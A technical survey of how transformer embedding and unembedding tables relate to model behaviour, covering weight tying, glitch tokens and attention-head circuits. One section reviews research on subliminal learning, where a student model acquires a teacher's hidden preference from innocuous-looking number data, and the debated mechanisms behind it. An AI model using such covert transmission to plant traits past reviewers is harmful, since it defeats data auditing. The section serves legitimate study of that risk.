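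A long vector therefore doesn't mean that a token matters more. If a token's output vector points away from most final states, extra length makes the token less likely by lowering its logit in nearly every context. Training could well produce such vectors for rare tokens, since almost every prediction pushes them away from the current state. On the input side, the first normalization gives all token vectors about the same length before they reach any attention head. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization* found that token counts can still be recovered afterwards, so the vectors' directions must also carry information about frequency.

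### Neighbors by spelling and by meaning

The closest neighbors of a common word are mostly the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. *Kronecker Embeddings* looked up 20 English words in the input tables of six models, after subtracting the average vector. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbors of "run" were all variants of this kind. In the two word families with the cleanest measurements, such variants made up about two-thirds of the top five, and "running" and "runner" were not in the top five for "run". Both tied and untied models showed this pattern. However, when a vocabulary contains five spellings of a word, a top-five list has little room for related words.

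Other tokens have neighbors with related meanings. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 medium places "Mazda" and "Toyota" near "Nissan", and "cops" and "NYPD" near "police". The neighbors of "Z" were mostly strings that start with z, and those of the fragment "oit" had no obvious connection. Lee and colleagues also counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbors. The count was 599 for "Nissan", 635 for "oit" and about 605 for a random vector. Tokens with coherent neighborhoods tended to fall below the random value, though the differences are small and the researchers judged coherence by eye.

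A controlled test gives firmer evidence that output vectors reflect meaning. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell from a token's output vector whether it belongs to a category in WordNet, a database that sorts words into groups such as animals. For Pythia-160M, median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 49.9%, about chance, before training to 87.4% at the end. By step 1,000, accuracy was higher for every category than for random sets of tokens matched for frequency, length and similar traits. Variants such as "dog" and "Dog" explain little of the result, since final accuracy was still 84.1% when they were kept in the same half of the data.

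Categories are easier to recover than exact relations. When Guha computed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" in an input table, "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but was not the nearest, even after excluding tokens that contained "king" or "woman".

### Tied tables resemble output tables

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether a tied table looks more like the input table or the output table of a comparable untied model. They compared two OLMo-1B training runs, one tied and one untied, and the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B. Two runs can differ by an arbitrary rotation, so comparing their raw vectors is uninformative. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a map from one table to the other and then averaged the cosine between each token's mapped vector and its vector in the target table. They tried both rotations (including reflections) and unrestricted linear maps:

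| Tables | Raw | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied output → tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input → tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo: untied input → untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Pythia output → GPT-Neo | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input → GPT-Neo | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Pythia input → Pythia output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

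In both pairs, the tied table is closer to the untied output table than to the untied input table. The differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves, because a linear map has so many parameters that fitting one even between two random tables of Pythia's size would give a cosine above 0.2.

The comparisons are also confounded, because the OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, and GPT-Neo and Pythia belong to different model families. As a second measure, which needs no fitted map, Lopardo and colleagues counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbors two tables share. The tied OLMo table shared 73% of neighbors with the untied output table and 50% with the untied input table. For Qwen3, a tied 4-billion-parameter model shared 71% with the output table of an untied 8-billion-parameter model and 37% with its input table. GPT-Neo's tied table shared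 41% with Pythia's output table and 37% with its input table, while Pythia's own two tables shared 61% with each other. The difference between these two families seems to outweigh the effect of tying, so this pair adds little evidence.

The near-zero raw cosines between an untied model's two tables are meaningful because both tables belong to the same residual stream, and rotating that stream does not change the cosine between a token's input and output vectors. Guha found these vectors largely orthogonal in several other untied models as well. On average, then, the direct path does not boost a token towards predicting itself. But in OLMo the two tables share 46% of nearest neighbors, so they group tokens in partly similar ways while using different directions of the stream.

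### Output gradients and the scaling test

Lopardo and colleagues explain the resemblance by the size of the gradients early in training. Each prediction changes the output vectors of all tokens, but only the input vectors of tokens in the text. After 20,000 steps of the untied OLMo-1B run, the output vectors had moved further from their starting values (average cosine 0.56) than the input vectors had (0.87). Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tied OLMo-1B and recorded the gradients from the input and output sides separately. The output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps.

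To test whether this imbalance causes the tied table to resemble the output table, the researchers retrained the tied model with its input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied table's similarity to the untied input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but they were tiny, and each setting was run only once. If the gradient shares had otherwise stayed at 70% for the output side and 30% for the input side, the multiplication would have raised the input side's share to about 68%. The tied table still remained much closer to the output table, so gradient size can explain only a small part of the resemblance. Benchmark results showed no consistent gain, and perplexity rose slightly, from 35.7 to 36.6.

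The resemblance is better established than its cause, and it makes a tied table better evidence about prediction than about how a model represents its input. If two tokens are close in a tied table, for example, that suggests the model predicts them in similar contexts, but it doesn't show that the first layer treats them alike. Lopardo and colleagues also used the tuned lens, a fitted method for reading intermediate states, to argue that tying makes early layers less effective, though they note that later layers may compensate.

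### Geometry shared across models

Yao and colleagues had argued that angles between vectors can support general claims only if they are stable across training runs. Lee and colleagues provided some evidence on this stability. They chose 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated these cosines across models of different sizes in the same family. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and low for Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models have untied tables. Their output tables agreed closely with those of the other sizes, but their input tables did not.

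The output tables might agree because they all have to solve the same prediction problem. But models within a family also share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, and *Kronecker Embeddings* notes that Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model partly to imitate the outputs of two larger ones. So their agreement is weaker evidence for that explanation than agreement between independently trained models would be.

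The relationship between a token and its nearest neighbors is more widely consistent across models. Lee and colleagues expressed each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbors and compared the weights across models. Most tokens had similar weights, including in Llama 3's input tables. Some tokens' weights had a similarity of zero, possibly because those tokens rarely or never appeared in training. The low overall correlation for untied input tables may therefore come mainly from pairs of unrelated tokens, whose cosines are small and could largely reflect the random starting values.

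Lee and colleagues then tested whether the shared geometry extends beyond the tables. They fitted a linear map between the output tables of two models and applied it to steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and refusal. Once mapped, vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could also change the behavior of the 8-billion-parameter model. This intervention shows that a map fitted only to output tables can carry over to intermediate states, but it doesn't show how either model produces the behavior.

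### Where the geometry comes from

Part of the geometry follows directly from word statistics. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks. The model has no learned embedding matrix, and each token enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The output matrix therefore has a row and a column for every token and serves as the direct path W_E W_U.

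If all weights start at zero, the model gives each of the V tokens a probability of 1/V. The first gradient step then raises the score of token j after token i whenever j follows i more often than that. With learning rate η, the entry for i and j becomes

η B_ij, where B_ij = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j | i) is how often token j follows it. B is a table of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. Im and colleagues proved that with a small learning rate or few steps, the output matrix after s steps stays close to sηB, and the other weights are close to products of B with similar statistics.

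One of these is the product BᵀB, which measures how interchangeable two tokens are. Its entry for two tokens is high if the same tokens tend to come before both. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "they" had high entries with "she" and "he", and "happy" with "sad" and "scared". Another statistic, called context, records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text. It linked "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

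The derivation also suggests why output vectors form clusters in a model with learned tables. Suppose the layers add little at first and the random rows of W_E, after normalization, are nearly at right angles to each other. The first training steps then make W_U approximately proportional to W_Eᵀ B, so the dot products between its columns are approximately proportional to BᵀB. Tokens that can fill the same place in a sentence therefore get similar output vectors, even if they are opposites like "happy" and "sad".

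Im and colleagues checked the theory on a three-layer model of this type trained on TinyStories. With a small learning rate, the cosine between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. They also compared the predicted similarities between token representations with those in Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward blocks. The match was strong early in training and then weakened, first in the earlier layers.

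Work on word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors by predicting nearby words, also covers the end of training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with showing in 2014 that word2vec's geometry comes from factoring a table of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec exactly. In this approximation, the final vectors depend only on the corpus statistics and the training settings, and the model learns one group of directions after another, each at right angles to the others.

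Symmetry in the statistics can even produce geometric shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. A table of such co-occurrences has the same values in every row, shifted by one place each time, and the main components of any table like this are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves places month k at

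(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12))

which is a circle. The circle survives even after removing every sentence that mentions two months, so it doesn't depend on months appearing side by side. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

### The same geometry without the same computation

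A table whose geometry mirrors the corpus is good evidence of what training taught the model about tokens, but it doesn't reveal which computation uses that knowledge. Word2vec has no layers, so a circle of months can arise without any mechanism for calendar arithmetic. A transformer with the same circle might answer "three months after October" by moving around it, or it might have memorized the answer. *Probability Signature* (2025) gives an example from simple number tasks, in which a purely linear model and one with a feed-forward layer developed a similar order among their output vectors. Circular number embeddings also don't reveal which computation uses them.

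The tables also don't develop at the same rate as the layers during training. He et al. found that Pythia's output table reorganizes mostly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier could already tell from the final state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but using the model's own output table to choose the matching verb still gave chance accuracy. The timing also depends on training settings. In 31-million-parameter models, raising only the output table's learning rate made the table develop earlier, but the final losses of all versions were within 0.06 nats of each other.

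He and colleagues also exchanged tables between stages of training. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb in 80% of test sentences. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when they replaced its output table with the finished model's and kept the same final states. But when they rotated the finished table to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above chance. A rotation preserves every vector length, cosine and nearest neighbor within the table, so no one could have predicted the drop from those measurements.

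## Predictions from the two tables, checked against behaviour

The direct path, W_E W_U, compares every input vector with every output vector, so it would expose a rotation of the output table, which would not show up in measurements within one table. It also gives a checkable prediction of which token should follow which.

### Why the direct path should predict the next token

In a model with no layers or normalization, the loss is lowest when the softmax of row i of W_E W_U matches P(j | i), the frequency with which token j follows token i. The ideal table is therefore

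(W_E W_U)_ij = log P(j | i) + c_i

where c_i can be any number, since the softmax cancels it. The rank limit means that a real table can only approximate this one. The prediction is therefore that W_E W_U holds bigram statistics.

Adding layers weakens the argument, because the logits become a sum in which the direct path is only one term, and training improves the sum as a whole. If a feed-forward block has learned that "York" follows "new", W_E W_U doesn't need to contain that fact. Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path of a larger model as a kind of residual that fills in the bigram statistics the other terms leave out.

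Weight tying makes the direct path's predictions worse. The entry for tokens i and j becomes e_i·e_j, the dot product of their rows in W_E. The table is therefore symmetric, and "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", which is wrong for English. The entry for a token with itself is ‖e_i‖², and another token can score higher only if its vector is longer than e_i and points in a similar direction. In GPT-2, the direct path's top prediction is almost always the input token itself. The full model doesn't simply repeat its input, so the layers must override the direct path. In GPT-Neo, the offset makes the direct path's top prediction the same token for every input.

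### Why the first feed-forward layer belongs in the calculation

A single neuron can do this. In the three-token example, the input vectors are (1, −1) for "new", (−1, 1) for "York" and (1, 1) for "shoes". If the output vectors are the same, the direct path after "new" gives logits of 2 for "new", −2 for "York" and 0 for "shoes", so the model repeats "new".

We now add a neuron with input vector (0.5, −0.5) and output vector (−2, 2), which is active only when its input is positive. Its activation is 1 for "new", 0 for "shoes" and 0 for "York", where the input is negative. The state after "new" becomes (1, −1) + (−2, 2) = (−1, 1), and the logits become −2 for "new", 2 for "York" and 0 for "shoes", so the model now predicts "York" instead of copying "new". The state after "York" doesn't change, so "new" still scores −2 there and the bigram works in only one direction.

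Trained models seem to do something similar. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched for the smallest set of weights that still lets a model make bigram predictions. Less than 0.2% of the parameters were enough, and most of them were in the first feed-forward layer. In the full models, the first layer often changes the state sharply, from resembling the current token to pointing towards the next one, and the subnetworks often reproduced this change. The search is unlikely to have assembled a bigram predictor that the full model never uses, because the selected weights overlapped strongly with those that matter most when pruning the model for general performance. Informal tests on GPT-2 also point to the importance of the first feed-forward block, since removing it ruins the model's predictions, while removing any other single feed-forward block does not.

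A better prediction from weights alone is therefore

(e_i + FF(norm(e_i))) W_U

where FF is the first feed-forward block and the vector in brackets is the token's effective embedding. An analyst can still compute it for the whole vocabulary without any text. It leaves out the first attention block, which in GPT-2 appears to contribute little. But the formula now includes a layer, so the two tables on their own did not predict the behavior.

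### Tokens that training barely touched

The tables are much better for identifying tokens that the model was hardly trained on. Developers usually build the tokenizer, often from different text, before they train the model, so some tokens in the vocabulary rarely or never occur in the model's training data. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to such "glitch tokens", which they had found close to the average of all the token vectors.

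Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this observation into a systematic test. Their indicators follow from how training changes each table.

In an untied model, an unused token's row of W_E receives no gradient. Only weight decay changes it, which many developers use to shrink all weights slightly at every step. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, an unused row shrinks to about a twentieth of its starting length in 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its starting length, which is usually small. The indicator for untied models is therefore the length of the token's row.

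This doesn't work for tied models, where each prediction also pushes the vectors of all incorrect tokens away from the final state. Tokens that are never correct move away from the same states, so their vectors come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders. Their indicator is one minus a token's cosine similarity to this average, and a small value suggests that training barely used the token.

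Land and Bartolo then tested the 2% of tokens that each indicator ranked as most suspicious, leaving out fragments of characters and tokens that normal text can't produce. They put each remaining candidate into repetitive prompts that lead a model to give a normal token a high probability. A candidate counted as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts.

| Model | Tables | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
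|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | tied | 999 | 49 | 5% |
| GPT-J 6B | untied | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Pythia 6.7B | untied | 993 | 14 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |

A low share doesn't mean the indicator failed, because the test always covers 2% of the vocabulary, however few under-trained tokens there are. Pythia's tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, so we should expect few such tokens.

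The OLMo v1.7 model gives a better measure of accuracy because Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of these, 191 met the criterion, and 175 of them were among the 993 candidates. About 18% of the candidates failed to appear when prompted, compared with 0.03% of the other tokens. OLMo's developers also supplied the number of times each token occurred in training. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts, from unused tokens to the most common ones.

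Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer also support the explanation. OLMo uses Pythia's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and in the main comparison it had 178 confirmed glitch tokens, while Pythia had 14. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in both of them but not in GPT-2. The problem therefore depends on the model's training data as well as on the token.

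This is the clearest success for evidence from the tables, because the inference is about training. A row that received almost no gradient can't contain much information about its token, whatever the layers do. The inference still requires knowing how the model was trained. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the length of its input vectors wasn't a usable indicator, and Land and Bartolo had to rely on the output table. In Pythia, weight decay applied only to rows in current use, so unused rows stayed short but didn't shrink to zero.

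The indicators reveal little about mechanism. A model can fail to repeat a token because its input vector doesn't identify it or because its output vector gives it a low logit in every context, and the prompts don't show which is the cause. The start-of-text marker in Jamba, for example, had clearly been trained as an input, but the model gave it a probability of only about 10⁻⁸ as an output. The indicators also don't predict what a model will do instead. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from open models that share a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the OpenAI models mishandled many of them. Some responses contained a different string, which the model then couldn't tell apart from the original, and others degenerated into repetition, but the length of a vector doesn't distinguish these failures.

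### Can output vectors carry a hidden preference?

Researchers have also used the output table to explain a stranger behavior, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that prefers owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too.

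Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that the preference passes from teacher to student through entangled tokens. W_U has many more columns than dimensions, so some unrelated tokens might have to share directions. If "owl" and "087" shared a direction, a teacher that favors "owl" would also write "087" slightly more often. A student that learned to write "087" more often would then become more likely to write "owl".

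How much this matters depends on the cosine between the two output vectors. If training moves the final state along the vector for "087" until that token's logit has risen by 5, the logit of another token with a vector of the same length rises by 5 times the cosine. A cosine of 0.5 would multiply the other token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 12. Random vectors of width 4,096 typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which would raise those odds by about 8%.

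Zur and colleagues looked for entangled numbers by telling Qwen-2.5 7B to love an animal, asking for its favorite animal, and noting which number tokens had the highest probability. When they instead told the model to love "087", "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely answers. Telling it to love "23" raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals. In the number data from Cloud and colleagues, most animals' entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's data than in the data for other animals. When Zur and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

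These tests show that numbers and animals are linked in the model's behavior, but they don't show that W_U is responsible, because the entangled numbers came from the logits, which depend on every layer. Readers of the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* raised this objection and asked for the cosines between the output vectors. One added that a limited width doesn't force unrelated tokens to overlap much.

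Choosing numbers by their logits can also mislead. *Was it owl a dream* examined logit changes that Zur and colleagues had published for ten animals. A preference for peacocks raised the logits of number tokens by around 9, while a preference for octopuses raised none of them. Each animal shifted the number logits largely as a group, so the "entangled" numbers may just be the upper end of ordinary variation. A shift common to all numbers wouldn't change which of them the teacher writes. *Was it owl a dream* describes its own small study as inconclusive.

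*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) then measured the missing cosines between the output vectors of 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in Llama 3.1. It compared each cosine with the animal's probability after a prompt telling the model to love the number. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model, so similarity accounts for only a few percent of the variation at best. In the larger model, using the vectors of the wrong animals still gave a correlation of about 0.06, more than half the original. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, showed no positive association between numbers and animals in their behavior for similarity to explain.

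Velmurugan prompted models but did not train any. The only comparison with trained students used published results for 16 animals. Vector similarity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with how well the preference transferred, which is suggestive but was not significant after Velmurugan's correction for multiple tests.

### What carries the preference in training

Schrodi and colleagues tested the explanation in training in 2025. According to Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, preferences still transferred when they removed the most entangled tokens, and also when the teacher always wrote its single most likely token. Zur and colleagues had suggested that the preference transfers because a teacher that samples tens of thousands of numbers will sometimes write unlikely ones, which never happens when the teacher always picks its most likely token.

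Schrodi and colleagues instead attributed the transfer to a small number of divergence tokens, places in the data where the teacher and the student would predict different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding these tokens from the student's training eliminated the effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between numbers and animals because it comes from changing the training.

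Number frequencies alone seem to carry more of the transfer in some models than in others. In the original experiments, as a commenter on Zur and colleagues' post pointed out, rearranging the numbers within each response greatly reduced transfer, although it left their frequencies unchanged. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that had no chat training. They replaced each number in a sequence with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in variants of Pythia-160M, but only 5–36% in OLMo-1B models. Number frequencies can therefore carry a preference, as Zur and colleagues' account requires, but this doesn't show that shared output directions link those numbers to the animal.

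Nief and colleagues provide evidence that much of the effect comes from the layers between the two tables. They trained students with LoRA, which adds a small, low-rank change to existing weight matrices. They applied it only to the attention and feed-forward weights, so the student's two tables stayed unchanged. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. Both conditions use the same W_U, so its geometry can't explain the difference. For other animals, applying the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and only in the feed-forward blocks of the first half of the layers, was enough to recover the effect.

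However, the paper's title is too strong. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did see it in Pythia-160M.

Madl's experiments show that shared output directions can transmit a preference under certain conditions. Madl trained a teacher based on Pythia-410M to favor one token, such as "seven". A student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except "seven", which Madl left out of the loss. The student's probability for "seven" still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5. When Madl removed the part of the output vector for "seven" that it shared with its nearest neighbors, the probability fell below 0.001. Removing an equally large set of random directions had no effect.

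The edit also shortens the vector, which could by itself lower the probability. Madl therefore also ran a test that left the vector unchanged and excluded the neighbors from the loss. Excluding 5, 20 and 100 neighbors lowered the probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 respectively, while excluding equally common random tokens had no effect. The preference also transferred with W_U frozen, so the student's layers had learned to move the state towards the neighbors. Through the fixed output table, that movement raised the probability of "seven".

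But these neighbors are words like "six", "eight" and "nine", and for "owl" they include "eagle". They reflect the similarity of meaning ordinarily found in output tables, not a link like the supposed one between "owl" and "087". Madl also tested number sequences, using a favorite digit as the hidden preference, and there too most of the digit's neighbors were other numbers. Removing the shared directions again stopped the transfer, but the digit's probability had reached only 0.017 without this removal, and Madl doesn't claim this is the main route for preferences.

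The remaining explanation is that a model can acquire a preference for a token by learning to favor tokens with similar output vectors. No one has shown that a preference for owls passes through numbers this way. This mechanism also seems to matter much less for behavior that involves more than a favorite token. When Madl trained students to imitate a teacher that agrees with false claims, leaving out words such as "yes" and "wrong", the students acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree. Leaving out those words' neighbors as well reduced this only to 59%.

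## Attention heads read from their weights

Behavior that the two tables can't explain must come from the layers between them. Attention heads are the easiest part of a layer to describe in terms of tokens, because everything a head does is matrix multiplication, apart from normalization and the softmax that sets the attention weights. Multiplying a head's weights by W_E and W_U gives two more tables, each with a row and a column for every token.

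### Two tables for each head

The first table describes where the head looks:

W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ = W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ

Its entry for tokens s and t is the attention score that a position holding s gives to a position holding t. The second table describes what the head then promotes:

W_E W_V W_O W_U = W_E W_OV W_U

Its entry for t and u is the amount the head adds to the logit of u when the head attends only to t.

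In a model with a single attention layer, no feed-forward blocks and no normalization, the direct path and these tables describe the whole computation, apart from the effects of position. Elhage and colleagues interpret such models as collections of skip-trigrams, which are patterns like "keep … in mind". The QK table links the current token "in" to the earlier token "keep", and the OV table links "keep" to the output "mind". Because a head stores these links separately, one that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such unwanted combinations in the weights.

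Reading the tables is still laborious. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. Scores in the QK table are comparable only within a row, because the softmax cancels any constant added to the whole row. An entry of zero can also mean that another head already performs that function. Some heads mostly attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, and a table of tokens doesn't show this.

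### A copying head

Take the three-token example again, in which W_E has the rows (1, −1) for "new", (−1, 1) for "York" and (1, 1) for "shoes". Let W_QK have the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The QK table is then:

| Current token | Score for "new" | Score for "York" | Score for "shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| York | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| shoes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let W_OV have the rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0). With the same W_U as before, the OV table is:

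| Attended token | Added to "new" | Added to "York" | Added to "shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| York | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| shoes | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The largest number in each row of the OV table is on the diagonal, so the head copies whichever token it attends to. In the text "York shoes new", the current token "new" gives scores of 4 to "York", 0 to "shoes" and −4 to itself. Without the usual division by a constant, the softmax puts 98% of the attention on "York". The head then adds about 2.9 to the logit of "York", 1.0 to that of "shoes" and −2.0 to that of "new". In the text "shoes new", the same head would attend mostly to "shoes" and raise the logit of "shoes" instead.

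Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models copied in this way. The QK tables restricted the copying to places where the copied token could plausibly come next.

### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

Nobody can check billions of entries by eye, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary. Write M for the OV table. A row vector v is an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ, if

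vM = λv

The vector v assigns a weight to every token. If λ is positive, attending to this mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

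The calculation takes little compute because M has low rank. Its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of W_O W_U W_E W_V, which is only 64 by 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. In the three-token example, the eigenvalues of M are 4.73, 1.27 and 0.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The two-token table with rows (6, −3) and (3, −1) has eigenvalues of about 4.30 and 0.70, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's logit and raises the other's. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so the test measures something like copying on average. The result also depends on the offset that the softmax cancels. Adding (0, −10) to every column of W_U in the three-token example doesn't change any probabilities, but the eigenvalues then sum to −4 instead of 6. Subtracting the average column of W_U from every column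 before computing the eigenvalues removes this dependence.

Copying can also be measured in other ways, such as by how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. None of these measures resolves what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copied the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than the words themselves.

### Heads that work in pairs

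In a deeper model, a head also reads what earlier heads have written. Suppose that a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes a transformed copy of it. A second-layer head can then score position j by the token at j − 1, using the table

W_E W_QK (W_OV′)ᵀ W_Eᵀ

where W_OV′ belongs to the first head. If this table has a strong diagonal, the second head finds the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If its OV circuit also copies, it repeats whatever came next the last time. This is an induction head, and its ordinary QK table, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ, would not reveal it.

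Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer model by measuring how large such products were for each pair of heads. All of these heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the combined QK table and the OV table, which the search did not guarantee because it used only the size of the products. The heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

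In a small enough model, the weight products can show the whole computation. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, no feed-forward blocks, and only 32 tokens and 32 positions. They multiplied out the weights over tokens, positions and the outputs of the earlier head. A single diagonal dominated each layer, showing that the first head attends to the previous position, the second attends to the label whose preceding item matches the query, and the output matrix reads off that label. In a simplified version of the model, they then trained only three numbers, one for each of these steps. The induction head still formed, slightly faster than before. However, the task requires only an induction head, and the products are complete only because they include every source that a head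 can read from.

### Reading every weight through the vocabulary

To extend the method to a full-size model, Dar and colleagues treated every state in GPT-2 medium as if it were a list of token scores. They start from a matrix R that undoes the projection onto the vocabulary, so W_U R = I. A state x then equals (x W_U) R, and an attention score becomes

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = (x_i W_U) (R W_QK Rᵀ) (x_j W_U)ᵀ

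The middle part of the equation is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, and the equation holds exactly in any layer. The OV circuit can be rewritten in the same way, as R W_OV W_U.

In practice, though, Dar and colleagues replaced R with the transpose of W_U. Because GPT-2's tables are tied, this brings back the tables W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ and W_E W_OV W_U, now applied to every layer. The transpose undoes the projection only if W_U W_Uᵀ is the identity matrix or a multiple of it. In the three-token example it is neither, and projecting (1, −1) and then applying the transpose gives (3, −2). Dar and colleagues used this approximation because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and they found that the top entries represented the original vector reasonably well with the transpose but poorly with the standard exact inverse.

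The evidence for reading heads this way is mixed. Dar and colleagues found pairs of tokens related by gender, geography or spelling in a few of the model's 384 heads, but they chose these heads by hand. On 60 film reviews, the most active weight vectors in a layer shared more top tokens with that layer's state than with a randomly chosen state. They also compared two versions of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting points. When projected onto the vocabulary, each layer's weights matched those of the same layer in the other version, while the raw weights showed no pattern. This is good evidence that the tables provide shared coordinates, since there is no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same basis.

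Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then projected the changes in its weights. Words such as "masterpiece" often appeared for W_Q, W_K and W_V, which read from the stream, but not for W_O, which writes to it. This result is harder to explain, because the projection has a firmer basis for weights that write, which would suggest the opposite pattern. None of these experiments tested whether changing a head affected the model's behavior as the head's table suggested.

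### Scoring heads for known relations

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested predictions about many heads at once. Their method, MAPS, starts from a relation, such as country to capital, and a list of pairs, such as France and Paris. A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the top k entries in the first token's row of W_E W_OV W_U. For most relations they set k to 10, or to 25 for models with a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with random heads.

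The study scored 20 relations covering factual knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. The models were GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

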